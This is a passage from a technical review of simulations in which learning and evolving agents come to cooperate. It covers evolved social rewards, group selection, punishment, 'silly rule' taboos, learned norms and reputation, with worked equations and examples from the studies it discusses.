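The group game of Henrich and Boyd, in which an altruist pays $C$ to add $B$ to a shared pot, helps to explain these results. Let $p_A$ be the average share of altruists in an altruist's group, and $p_S$ the average share in a selfish agent's group. Altruists then earn $p_A B - C$ on average and selfish agents earn $p_S B$, so altruism spreads when

$$(p_A - p_S)\,B > C$$

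This is a form of Hamilton's rule, which biologists usually write as $rb > c$, where $r$ is how closely the helper and recipient are related.

In random groups of $N$ from a large population, $p_A - p_S$ is only $1/N$, because the only systematic difference is that an altruist's group includes the altruist itself. Altruism then spreads only if $B/N > C$, in which case contributing leaves the contributor better off and there is no dilemma. If altruists meet only altruists, the difference is 1 and altruism spreads whenever $B > C$. The shared network has the same effect, since a generous network never plays against a selfish one.

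Selecting the shared network on the group's total score adds little to this, because crediting the network with the score of one random player would rank the networks in the same order. Over many games, that player's score would average a fifth of the group's total.

The evolved preferences differed between the two games. In Cleanup one of the two numbers in $\mathbf{v}$ ended up near zero, which left a single active unit. Wang and colleagues concluded that it was enough there for agents to find others' rewards rewarding. In Harvest both numbers were large, with opposite signs. A network like that can change direction. For example, if both units add up the group's recent rewards $x$, and one of them responds only above 10, the internal reward could be

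$$u = x - 2\max(0,\, x - 10)$$

which rises until the group's running total reaches 10 and then falls. Such an agent would be glad to see others eat, but not too fast. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest that Harvest needed a more complex preference to guard against overharvesting. This reading is tentative because the weights in $\mathbf{W}$, which determine how much each player counts, were positive but otherwise arbitrary.

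### What the designers still supplied

These preferences evolved, but the designers set up the simulations so that selection would favour them. With assortative matching, a program measured each agent's cooperativeness directly and chose its partners, so no agent could gain by appearing more cooperative than it was. With the shared network, no player could have a more selfish preference than the rest of its group. This removed the main obstacle to this kind of evolution in nature, which is that selfish individuals can prosper inside altruistic groups.

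Every agent also knew exactly what the others were earning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and propose adding noise or even deception. Mohamed and colleagues have since shown that agents can often manage with estimates of what others earn, though they wrote the agents' preferences by hand. Knowing how others are doing also does not by itself motivate agents to help. In a food-sharing simulation in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), agents that could observe a partner's internal state helped it only when the designers coupled that state to the agents' own.

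Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared network might represent a cultural norm, which spreads when the groups that hold it do well. For this to explain human evolution, groups must have been uniform enough, and competed hard enough, for selection between them to matter. Researchers have long disputed whether human groups met these conditions.

### The dispute over group selection

Until the 1960s, biologists often explained a trait by its benefit to the group or the species. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) describes how two critics changed this. George Williams argued that selection among individuals could explain the same traits more simply. John Maynard Smith's analysis suggested that group selection works only under restrictive conditions, such as small groups with little migration between them, and that selfish individuals otherwise take over. From the 1970s,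 group selection returned as multilevel selection, which divides evolutionary change into change within groups and change between them.

For example, let $B = 5$ and $C = 1$, and take two groups of ten, one with eight altruists and one with two. Everyone leaves 10 offspring plus their gain or loss from the game. In the first group altruists leave 13 and selfish members 14, and in the second they leave 10 and 11. The share of altruists falls within both groups, from 80 to 78.8 per cent and from 20 to 18.5 per cent, but rises from 50 to 51.7 per cent overall because the more altruistic group has more offspring. This increase won't last unless altruists keep ending up together when new groups form.

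In terms of multilevel selection, selection between groups outweighed selection within them. Hamilton's rule, from kin selection theory, gives the same answer. The difference between $p_A$ (0.68) and $p_S$ (0.32) is 0.36, and multiplying it by the benefit of 5 gives 1.8, which is more than the cost of 1. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, therefore treats the two theories as different perspectives on one process. Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, replies that not all group selection is kin selection and that Hamilton's rule sometimes gets the direction of selection wrong. Martins and Nomura, who reviewed 94 studies, argue that translating one set of equations into another does not establish what caused the change, and that the two sides are often answering different questions.

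Either theory can describe the shared reward network, so whether the two are equivalent matters less here than whether real groups resemble Wang and colleagues' groups. Culture makes that resemblance more plausible than genes do. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* explains that conformity and norms can make group members more alike in behaviour than they are genetically. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, studied 759 people from nine clans in four Kenyan pastoral societies and found that people were more willing to cooperate with members of culturally similar groups. Cultural group selection predicts this, but people might also find it easier to trust those whose norms they know.

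However, *The cancellation effect at the group level* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2020) showed that cooperation evolves much less easily when groups compete mainly with their neighbours, because a cooperative group's neighbours tend to be cooperative too and are therefore harder to beat. Wang and colleagues' reward networks avoided this problem because they had no neighbours and competed across the whole population.

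### Selection without a matchmaker

Relatives can end up together without anyone sorting them. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) simulated up to 2,500 agents on a grid with no fitness score. Agents die when they run out of energy and can reproduce when they have enough. Their neural networks change only by mutation, so the agents learn nothing during their lives. An agent can give a meal's worth of energy to an adjacent agent.

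When the researchers made survival harder for infants, for instance by reducing the energy they got from food, agents fed others more and directed more of that food to their own offspring. The researchers then removed possible causes one at a time. Hiding which infants were an agent's own weakened the pattern, but placing newborns at random locations weakened it more. Being born next to a parent thus played much of the role that the matchmaking program played in Wang and colleagues' work. But offspring here are near-copies of a single parent, so the result explains parental care better than it explains cooperation among strangers.

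In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) combined this kind of open-ended selection with learning. Their simulated prey and predators inherit only a set of reward weights, for eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators, so each newborn has to learn how to behave from scratch. In most of the five main runs, prey evolved a positive reward for seeing other prey, and scarcer food lowered that reward. In one run, two lineages lived side by side, one relying on company for protection and the other on turning away from predators. This comes closer than Wang and colleagues' experiment to a social reward that evolves unaided. But the reward depends on whether a neighbour is present, not on how it is doing, so it gave the prey no motive to help each other.

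*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) describes a simpler experiment, which tests whether learners act on a concern for kin when they are given one. Each of 64 Q-learners had a string of six genes, and its reward was its own payoff plus a share of its partner's, equal to the fraction of genes the two had in common. In a prisoner's dilemma, agents learned to cooperate with a partner when that fraction exceeded the ratio of cost to benefit, as Hamilton's rule predicts. The researchers set the weighting themselves, so it was not subject to selection.

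### When others can see how altruistic an agent is

Altruism can also pay for itself if it changes how others behave. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, modelled 10,000 agents that inherit a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 and value an outcome at

$$(1-\delta) \times \text{own payoff} + \delta \times \text{partner's payoff}$$

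Two agents meet once, see each other's $\delta$, and play a Nash equilibrium of the game as they value it, but they reproduce according to their real payoffs. The model doesn't involve groups, and in the main version agents meet at random.

In a prisoner's dilemma with $T = 5$, $P = 1$ and $S = 0$, an agent will cooperate with a cooperator if $\delta$ exceeds $(T-R)/(T-S)$, and even with a defector if $\delta$ exceeds $(P-S)/(T-S)$. With $R = 4.5$, these thresholds are 0.1 and 0.2. Agents with $\delta$ below 0.1 always defect, those above 0.2 always cooperate, and those in between are conditional cooperators, who cooperate with altruists and defect against the selfish. This reciprocity follows from the agents' values and their knowledge of each other, without anyone having programmed it.

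A slightly altruistic agent can earn more than a selfish one, because partners who see its altruism cooperate with it. In a population that began entirely selfish, cooperation evolved when $R$ was above 4, the point at which conditional cooperators become possible. But cooperation remained unstable. Conditional cooperators sometimes fail to coordinate with each other, so unconditional cooperators gradually replace them. Defectors then exploit the unconditional cooperators until conditional cooperators recover.

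The result depends on $\delta$ being visible and never negative. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives an example where visible preferences favour spite. Two people fish in a shared lake, and each one's catch reduces the other's. If both care only about their own success, each scores 16. A spiteful person, who values their own score minus half the other's, fishes harder. The other anticipates this and fishes less, so the spiteful person scores 16.02 and the other 14.98. The gain of 0.02 is enough for spite to enter the population.

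Spite would make no difference in Salahshour and Couzin's prisoner's dilemma, where selfish agents already defect, but it could matter in chicken, which they also studied. With the payoffs in the first section of this report, a spiteful agent with $\delta = -0.5$ would defect whatever its partner did. In their simulations of chicken, agents evolved just enough altruism to cooperate with everyone. Those agents would earn 3 from each other, while a spiteful newcomer would earn 4 from them.

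Real agents can also fake their altruism. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) cites economic models that address this. In Hopkins's model, altruistic acts are a costly signal that attracts better partners. In Heller and Mohlin's, the ability to deceive others about one's preferences evolves alongside the preferences.

### Learning a social reward from the group's results

Engineers can also infer a social reward from examples instead of evolving it, as Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) did in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*. They recorded 500 games in which two agents moved at random in a small version of Harvest, and they removed apples halfway through each game. They ranked the games by how well the pair withstood the loss, based on consumption, remaining apples, equality and the time between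 meals. They then fitted a reward function that gives higher totals to higher-ranked games, and trained new agents on a mixture of this reward and each agent's own reward for apples.

The new agents ate the last apple in 13.2 per cent of test games. In a larger world with four agents, they ate it in 6 games out of 50, compared with 25 out of 50 for agents rewarded only for their own apples. The designers defined what counted as a good outcome, and for the best version they also hand-picked six features, such as the number of apples left and each agent's distance from the nearest one. Only the weights on those features were learned from the data. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, go further and have language models write and revise whole reward programs, which they keep or discard by selection, but they have tested this only on single-agent tasks.

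## Simulations of punishment and shared rules

Selfish agents may also behave well because others punish them when they don't. For this to work, the agents must agree on what counts as wrong, and enough of them must punish it, even though each would do better to leave the punishing to others. Most of the simulations build in the rule, the reason to enforce it, or both, and the agents have to learn the rest.

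### A taboo on poisonous berries

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained a population of 12 independent learners, eight of which played in each 1,000-step episode. The agents ate berries of 24 colours, worth 4 points each, which grew back quickly enough that the agents didn't have to compete for them. One colour was poisonous. The poison had no effect for the first 100 steps after an agent ate it, but then reduced the agent's reward to 1 point per berry.

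The poison takes away far more reward than the berry provides. An agent that eats a berry every five steps loses 0.6 points per step once the poison takes effect. This loss adds up to about 22 points when discounted to the moment of eating, using Köster and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99. But the agent eats about 20 other berries before the loss begins, and it receives no signal showing which berry caused it.

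Each population trained under one of three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, the "important rule" condition, eating a poisonous berry marked an agent by changing its colour in the other agents' view but not in its own. In the third, the "silly rule" condition, eating one particular harmless berry marked an agent in the same way.

Agents in all three conditions could fire a beam at each other. A hit took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. If the target was marked, the shooter also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappeared.

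These payoffs determine when it makes sense to obey and to enforce. If an agent that eats a taboo berry gets hit for it with probability $p$, the berry is worth

$$4 - 35p$$

which is negative once $p$ exceeds 4/35, or about 11 per cent. If the hit comes 50 steps later, discounting raises the threshold to about 19 per cent, so slow punishment deters less. For a shooter whose target is marked with probability $q$, a hit is worth

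$$35q - 20$$

which is positive only if $q$ exceeds 20/35, or about 57 per cent. An agent that can't yet tell marked agents from unmarked ones therefore does better not to fire at all, and this is before counting the time it spends aiming.

Agents learned to avoid the poison under either set of rules, but never without one. After the early stages of training, groups with rules also earned more than groups without them, even counting the points lost through punishment. Agents consistently learned first to stop hitting unmarked agents, which only lost them points. They then became better at hitting marked ones, and the number of those hits rose. They started to leave the taboo berries alone only after that, and the hits declined because there were fewer marked agents.

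The taboo worked by solving a credit assignment problem. It replaced a loss that came 100 steps later with one that could come almost at once, and agents did not have to learn what the poison did. It did not solve a social dilemma, because an agent that eats poison harms only itself.

Köster and colleagues write that they did not model how the rules emerged, and that they gave agents a "hefty reward" for punishing whatever the environment classified as wrong. They compare this to medieval Iceland, where an official declared the law, but citizens enforced it themselves and could take an outlaw's property. The agents learned to recognise marked agents, chase and hit them, and avoid the berries that led to being hit.

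### Why a pointless taboo helped

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) introduced the term "silly rule" for a rule that brings no direct material benefit to anyone else when an agent follows it. Its example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, who make many more arrows than they need and keep them warm in smoke. In one season, ethnographers counted 402 arrows carried on nine hunting trips, and the hunters used only nine of them. Other villagers mocked the one man who made longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers.

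For part of the training, groups with both an important rule and a "silly rule", a taboo on a harmless berry, earned more than groups with the important rule alone. They did so even though the extra taboo put good food off limits and each punishment for breaking it lowered the group's total score by 20 points. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods and compared 15 populations in each condition. Groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, and the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after a correction for making ten comparisons.

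Their explanation is that enforcing and obeying are different skills. Chasing and hitting a marked agent is the same task whichever rule the agent broke, but to obey each rule, agents have to learn which berry to avoid. A second taboo doubles the number of forbidden berries, so early in training there are more marked agents and more chances to practise hitting them. Once punishment is quick and reliable, agents learn faster to avoid both forbidden berries, including the one that matters. Later in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one, even though twice as many were available.

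To check this in individual agents, Köster and colleagues copied agents at 20 points in training and put each copy in a room containing only a berry or a marked agent. They switched off learning and measured how many steps the agent took to eat the berry or hit the other agent, up to a limit of 30. Agents trained with the silly rule learned sooner to avoid the poisonous berry, and they hit the marked agent more quickly.

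The researchers also tested whether populations whose agents were quick to punish early in training were better at avoiding poison later. In the important-rule condition, early punishment had a strong negative correlation (−0.86) with later poison-eating in the single-agent tests. In the silly-rule condition the correlation was −0.46, which could be chance ($p = 0.085$). This weaker correlation is only weak evidence against the explanation, because nearly all the silly-rule populations punished a lot and ate little poison, leaving little variation to correlate. The comparison between conditions is better evidence, since they differed only in the extra taboo.

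An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), found that some populations with only the important rule relapsed into hitting unmarked agents after learning not to, while none with the silly rule did. It also found that the benefit of the silly rule tended to be larger with more players, more types of berry and a longer delay before the poison took effect, although none of these trends was steady. For example, the benefit peaked at eight players.

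The advantage in earnings disappeared by the end of training, when agents with a single taboo had also had enough practice and the extra taboo still reduced earnings. The silly rule helped by giving agents practice, and a designer who wants agents that enforce rules well could presumably provide that practice some other way. Köster and colleagues also caution that a rule that raises average payoffs in a simulation did not necessarily evolve in human societies for that reason. An evolutionary account would have to explain where the reward for punishing came from.

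### Silly rules as a source of information

The earlier model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gives a different reason why silly rules might help, based on what agents see rather than what they practise. Its agents don't learn to punish. Each of a group's 100 members is permanently either a punisher or a non-punisher, and the members don't know how many punishers there are.

Members of a group meet in pairs, a potential victim and a bystander, under a rule drawn at random each time. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when it doesn't. Silly rules don't affect the victim's payoff. Before each encounter, punishers lose a small amount $c$ by signalling that they are punishers, and any member can leave the group for good and receive 0 from then on. When $c = 0$, staying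 is worthwhile if more than half the members are punishers.

Each member estimates the share of punishers as

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ start at values that express its initial beliefs, and rise by 1 for each punisher and each non-punisher it meets. A member that starts at 30 and 20 believes the share is 0.6 and is fairly sure of it, so meeting one non-punisher lowers the estimate only to 0.59. A member that starts at 1.2 and 0.8 also believes the share is 0.6, but a single non-punisher lowers its estimate to 0.4, and it may leave a group that was worth staying in.

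Silly rules reduce this risk because they let members see how others behave when nothing is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added silly encounters without changing the rate of important ones. If nine encounters in ten concern silly rules, a member observes ten bystanders for every important encounter. The researchers proved that if signalling is free, the loss from members' initial uncertainty approaches zero as the proportion of silly encounters approaches 1.

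They then simulated 1,000 groups for each setting. When 60 per cent of members were punishers but members were unsure of this, about three quarters of the groups in which nine in ten encounters involved silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with about 50 members left on average. Groups with fewer silly rules survived less often, and those that survived lost most of their members. When only 40 per cent were punishers, and members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. In both cases, members of groups with many silly rules learned faster how common punishers were.

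However, signalling was worthwhile only if it reduced payoffs very little. When 60 per cent of members are punishers, an important encounter is worth 0.2 on average to the victim. A member is the victim half the time, so each important encounter is worth 0.1 to a member on average. A punisher that loses $c$ before every encounter breaks even at $c = 0.1$ if all rules are important, but only at $c = 0.01$ if nine encounters in ten involve silly rules. In the simulations where members were already confident about each other, a loss of 0.02 per encounter made groups with many silly rules collapse quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size.

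This model has much more built in than the berry experiment does. The rules, the punishers and the outsider's response to them are all fixed, and the members learn only how common punishers are and whether to stay. The two results therefore support each other only loosely. In both, more rules mean more opportunities to learn about enforcement, but the members in this model learn whether enforcement exists, while the agents in the berry experiment learn how to carry it out.

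Silly rules have since become a research tool. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes 48 invented norms for testing whether language models can pick up a community's rules from its behaviour, because a model can't have learned an invented norm from its training data.

### When punishing doesn't pay

In Köster and colleagues' simulation, agents gained 15 points from every justified hit. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) tested what happens when punishers lose points instead. Groups of five deep Q-learners played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each round, agents could punish their own partner under direct punishment, while under third-party punishment, agents outside the pair could punish the two players. The punisher lost 10 points and the target lost 3, and an agent that punished a defector received a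 reward.

In one scheme the reward was 7, so punishing a defector lost the punisher 3 points overall. The agents didn't learn to punish, and no population learned to cooperate. In the other scheme the reward was 12, so the punisher gained 2 points overall, and every type of population learned to cooperate.

The smaller reward was a fair test of a popular solution to second-order free-riding. Punishing a defector raised an agent's public reputation, and in some populations agents chose partners by reputation, so a punisher could in principle recover its 3 points by attracting better partners. The agents never learned to do this, perhaps because a punisher loses points for many rounds before it benefits. So in this experiment, as in the berry world, agents enforced a rule when the designers rewarded them for doing so.

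With the larger reward, third-party punishment produced somewhat more cooperation than direct punishment. Combining the two produced the most cooperation, and did so in the fewest episodes. However, populations with direct punishment alone earned the most total reward, and those with both kinds earned the least.

The reason is that third-party punishers kept punishing cooperators by mistake. Punishing a defector lowers the two agents' combined score by only 1 point, but punishing a cooperator lowers it by 13. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation rose so fast under third-party punishment that agents met too few defectors to learn whom to punish. Under direct punishment, agents defected and punished almost indiscriminately for a long early period, which gave them plenty of examples to learn from. After that they punished only defectors, and rarely. The silly berry taboo also relieved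 a shortage of violations. Agents need others to break a rule in order to learn to enforce it, but they have fewer violations to learn from as enforcement improves.

### Learning what the group disapproves of

In all of these simulations, the designers decided what was wrong. Vinitsky and colleagues left that to the agents. The public record that their agents learn from covers every occasion on which one agent could have hit another. Each entry contains a context $c$, which is what the potential shooter saw, and a number $z$, which is 1 if it fired a hit and 0 if it held back. An agent uses the record to train a classifier $\Psi$, a neural network that estimates the probability of punishment from the context. Over $M$ entries, training minimises

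$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{(c,z)}\Big[z\log\Psi(c) + (1-z)\log\big(1-\Psi(c)\big)\Big]$$

This is the standard loss for a yes-or-no prediction. If the target was hit, an estimate of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, while an estimate of 0.1 adds 2.30.

The agent then receives an extra reward $\Omega$ whenever it hits someone:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if } \Psi(c) \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if } \Psi(c) < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

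If an agent doesn't hit anyone, $\Omega$ is zero. Agents therefore get no reward for obeying the norm and no penalty for failing to enforce it. Their only reason to obey is to avoid being hit. A first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second within 50 steps deducts 10 points and removes the target for another 25.

The way the classifier is trained helps to explain how a norm gets started. Hits are rare, so Vinitsky and colleagues sampled 32 hits and 1,024 non-hits at a time and gave each group equal weight in the loss. As a result, $\Psi$ exceeds 0.5 whenever punishment is more likely than average in a given context, even if it is still very unlikely. Suppose that half of the agents in view are grey and half are red, and that by chance agents hit grey ones 4 per cent of the time and red ones 2 per cent. A well-trained classifier would then output about 0.57 for grey and 0.40 for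 red. Agents would then receive a bonus for hitting grey agents and a penalty for hitting red ones, so the small difference would grow. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

They tested the agents in two games where a group has to agree on one kind of work and then get its members to do it. One was the variant of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution. The other was Allelopathic Harvest, a simplified version of a game from *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020), which had 24 players and 685 plants in five colours.

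In the simplified version, 16 agents share 384 berry sites, each of which is red, green or blue. An agent can replant a site in another colour, which takes time that it could spend eating. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other. At each step, a site ripens with a probability proportional to the number of sites of its colour. With $r$, $g$ and $b$ sites of each colour, the expected number of berries that ripen per step is at most

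$$0.0000025\,(r^2 + g^2 + b^2)$$

This comes to 0.12 if the colours are equally common and 0.37 if all sites are the same colour. A group can triple its food supply by settling on one colour, but its members disagree about which one, and each would rather eat than plant.

Vinitsky and colleagues ran Allelopathic Harvest 20 times and the Cleanup variant 10 times, and compared the results with those of learners without the classifier. In both games, agents with the classifier converged on one kind of work more often and collected more reward, even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. The number of hits was about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and higher in Cleanup, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom they hit. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents with the colour of a free-rider or of the second most common berry became more likely to be hit than agents with the colour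 of the dominant berry.

### A norm that none of them preferred

In some runs of Allelopathic Harvest, the group settled on blue, which is nobody's favourite. If all sites are blue, every berry is worth 1 point to whoever eats it. If all were red, half the agents would get 2 points per berry and the other half would still get 1. If the berries were shared out in the same way, changing from blue to red would make half the group better off and nobody worse off.

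The norm begins by accident. If agents happen to plant more blue than other colours early on, and happen to hit those who don't, their classifiers learn to classify planting blue as approved, regardless of what the agents like to eat. The extra reward then leads agents to enforce planting blue, and the bandwagon effect establishes it as the norm.

The ripening rule helps keep the group on the blue norm. While a group is replanting its blue sites in red, it has both colours, and both ripen slowly. Even if only the agents that like red ate the red berries, the group would earn less than it did with blue alone until more than two thirds of the sites were red. An agent that starts replanting alone makes the food supply worse and attracts punishment. Boyd and Richerson showed in theory that punishment can hold almost any rule in place, and this is an example. The blue norm is still much better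 than no norm, though. With all sites blue, the group can earn up to 0.37 points per step, compared with at most about 0.2 with equal numbers of each colour, even if every berry went to an agent that liked that colour best.

Groups that had converged on blue were less stable than those that had converged on red or green. Late in training, their mix of colours shifted slightly, while the mix in the red and green groups hardly changed.

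### What the learned norms depended on

Vinitsky and colleagues changed the design in three ways to see which parts mattered, using ten runs of the Cleanup variant for each.

In the main experiments, the researchers stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps in Cleanup and 100 million in Allelopathic Harvest. When they let the classifiers keep learning, the group's return rose sharply at first and then fell back. They couldn't establish why, but they suggested two explanations. Agents sometimes fire at random while exploring, and once nearly everyone cooperates, most of these shots hit cooperators, so the classifiers may learn to classify cooperation as wrong. Or agents may follow the norm so consistently that the classifiers no longer see violations and forget how to recognize them.

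When each agent could learn only from the punishments it saw itself, groups still did better than ordinary learners but worse than groups with the public record. Groups did only slightly worse when the reward and the penalty were both 0.9 than when the penalty was twice the reward, so the exact balance matters little. The norm did, however, require freezing the classifiers. The designers chose a moment when the classifiers worked well and fixed the agents' idea of wrongdoing from then on, which limits how far these groups can be said to maintain a norm themselves.

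The designers also influenced which norms were possible. The classifier's input is a single image, so it can learn a norm only if violations leave a visible trace. In both games that trace is the agent's colour, which turns back to grey when the agent eats. In an early version of Allelopathic Harvest, agents that ate a berry in a well-planted field looked like free-riders, and they learned to replant berries rapidly to keep their colour. Vinitsky and colleagues then removed the need for this replanting by changing the rule so that agents turn grey less often when one colour dominates.

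These agents learned the content of their norms to a greater extent than any other agents in this section's experiments, but they chose it from a short list of colours. Köster and colleagues suggest that this approach could be combined with their own. A small conformist tendency, like the one Vinitsky and colleagues supplied, would then reward agents for punishing others, as the environment did for the berry-eating agents.

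### Hints and messages

People often enforce norms with a frown or a warning, and seldom with a fine. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, compared such milder reactions in a simulated pandemic. Each of 100 Q-learners moved between its home, a park, a café and a vaccination clinic, and 30 of them were infected at the start. The designers supplied one norm, that infected agents must stay out of public places. Other agents could respond to a violation in several ways:

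- A sanction forced the violator to quarantine at home.
- A message told it what sanction it risked. The researchers adapted these messages from *Punish and Voice*, which combined punishment with statements of the norm in an experiment with people and a simulation. The agent treated a message as a 50 per cent chance of a sanction.
- An expression of emotion, such as coldness, acted as a mild punishment in itself.
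- A hint was also an expression of attitude, but the agent inferred from it that a sanction might follow, with a probability of 30 per cent.

One society had no reactions, and all the others used sanctions. Three of the societies with sanctions replaced about half of them with a milder reaction. The table shows averages over 20 runs.

| Society | Healthy | Dead | Vaccinated | Infected agents staying home |
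|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reactions | 46% | 41% | 82% | 61% |
| Sanctions only | 78% | 20% | 37% | 96% |
| Sanctions and messages | 76% | 21% | 35% | 95% |
| Sanctions and emotions | 67% | 29% | 33% | 95% |
| Sanctions and hints | 98% | 2% | 94% | 99% |

Tzeng and colleagues count a behaviour as a norm when more than 90 per cent of agents adopt it. By that standard, staying home when infected became a norm in every society with sanctions, but vaccination became one only in the society with hints. They emphasise that nobody had imposed vaccination.

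Getting vaccinated was, however, one of the goals that earned agents a reward, and 82 per cent did so in the society where nobody reacted to anything. The rate fell to about a third in three of the four societies with sanctions. The clinic counted as a public place, so the rate may have fallen because agents learned to stay away to avoid quarantine. Since infected agents stayed home at similar rates in all four societies with sanctions, the low death rate in the society with hints was probably due mostly to vaccination. But Tzeng and colleagues don't show how hints would lead agents back to the clinic.

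It is also unclear whether hints work better than messages, because only the agents that received hints responded to emotion. The designers also decided what a hint meant, and all communication was honest. In real life, a frown is ambiguous, and people have to learn what it is about.

### Punishing whatever does harm

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, object that it is unrealistic to reward agents for punishing. They also found that such rewards can backfire. In the Coin Game, two agents that used a norm classifier and got a bonus for punishing in line with it ended up punishing every action. They relied on the bonus for reward and never learned to collect coins.

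In their own method, an agent treats whatever harms it as wrongdoing. It trains a network to predict which of another agent's possible actions would reduce its own reward the most. The network gives each action a probability, with higher probabilities for more harmful actions. An action counts as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely. The fine for defection is proportional to the action's probability, and the most harmful action incurs the full fine. If four actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.25, so the first incurs the full fine, the second 60 per cent of it, and the others nothing. The punisher also loses reward in the same proportion.

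The punisher also tracks whether punishment works. It compares how often the other agent defects from one period to the next, and it punishes less often the larger the share of past periods in which defection did not decline.

For a public goods game, Tang and colleagues worked out how large the fine has to be. Each of five players can put 1 point into a pot, which is tripled and shared equally. A contributor gets 0.6 back and so loses 0.4. If each of the other four fines a player $\delta$ for not contributing, contributing is better when

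$$4\delta > 0.4, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \delta > 0.1$$

In simulations, the fine had to be somewhat larger. When it was 0.2, agents learned to cooperate fully only if the cost of punishing was low, but at 0.3 or more they did so at every cost tested.

The method also did better than seven others in the Coin Game, a snowdrift game, a stag hunt and a foraging game based on Köster and colleagues' forbidden berries. When Tang and colleagues replaced the trained predictor with a random one, the benefit largely vanished, and the collective reward in the foraging game dropped from 439 to 61. When they removed the adaptive part, so that agents always punished defection, the reward hardly changed (438.8 instead of 439.3). Agents that learn from punishment soon stop defecting, so it no longer matters how persistently others would punish them. Adapting reduced punishers' losses only against opponents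 whose behaviour was fixed and did not respond to punishment. These totals also leave out the reward agents lost to fines and to punishing others.

Tang and colleagues' agents learned what harms them and how to avoid fines, but the designers supplied the enforcement. The agents received no reward for punishing. A formula decided whether they punished and lowered their reward when they did. This design rules out second-order free-riding, because no agent can learn to leave the punishing to others. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiments, agents could refuse to punish when it would lower their own reward, and they did refuse.

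Their method also lets each agent define wrongdoing for itself. An agent punishes whatever is bad for it, and the agents never have to agree. This makes little difference in the test games, because actions that harm one agent mostly harm the group too. But in a world like Harvest, taking even one apple from a full tree leaves less for everyone else, so an agent using this method might fine a neighbour for harvesting sustainably.

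## Simulations of reputation, trade, contracts and taxes

Punishment usually reduces the reward of both the punisher and the target. People also keep order by avoiding those who cheated them, trading, signing contracts and paying taxes. Researchers have simulated all of these, but had to build much more into some simulations than others. Agents that choose their own partners need little beyond that choice, whereas designers specify all of a simulated government's powers.

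### Choosing partners

When agents can choose whom to play with, a defector risks running out of partners. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, if everyone else cooperates, a cooperator gets 3 per game and a defector gets 4. The cooperator therefore earns more overall if it plays over a third more games than the defector.

*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) tested whether learning agents come to cooperate when they can choose their partners. The population passed through several phases, each with its own dominant strategies, and mostly cooperated after about 15,000 episodes. When the program instead paired agents at random, they quickly learned to defect and never stopped.

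An agent needs information about potential partners to choose well among them. Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that earlier studies kept this information very simple. In one, an agent's reputation depended only on its most recent action. In another, each agent relied on its own experience, so reputations couldn't spread through gossip. In studies with public reputations, the designers usually decided which actions earned a good reputation.

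### Learning how to judge others

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, left that decision to the agents. In their method, COOPER, each agent $i$ keeps a score $\xi_{i\to j}$ between −1 and 1 for every other agent $j$. The designers attach no meaning to a high or low score. At each step, an agent does three things:

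1. It merges its own scores with those of its neighbours on a social network.
2. It decides whether to cooperate with its current partner, based on the partner's score and an estimate of its own reputation.
3. It updates the partner's score, based on what both of them did in their last two encounters.

Each of the three tasks has its own neural network, and the reward from the game trains them all. Song and colleagues linked the networks by training the action network on the updated scores. When an action brings more reward than expected, training makes the agent more likely to repeat it and adjusts the judging networks towards scores that lead to that action. A way of judging others therefore spreads only if it helps the agent that uses it.

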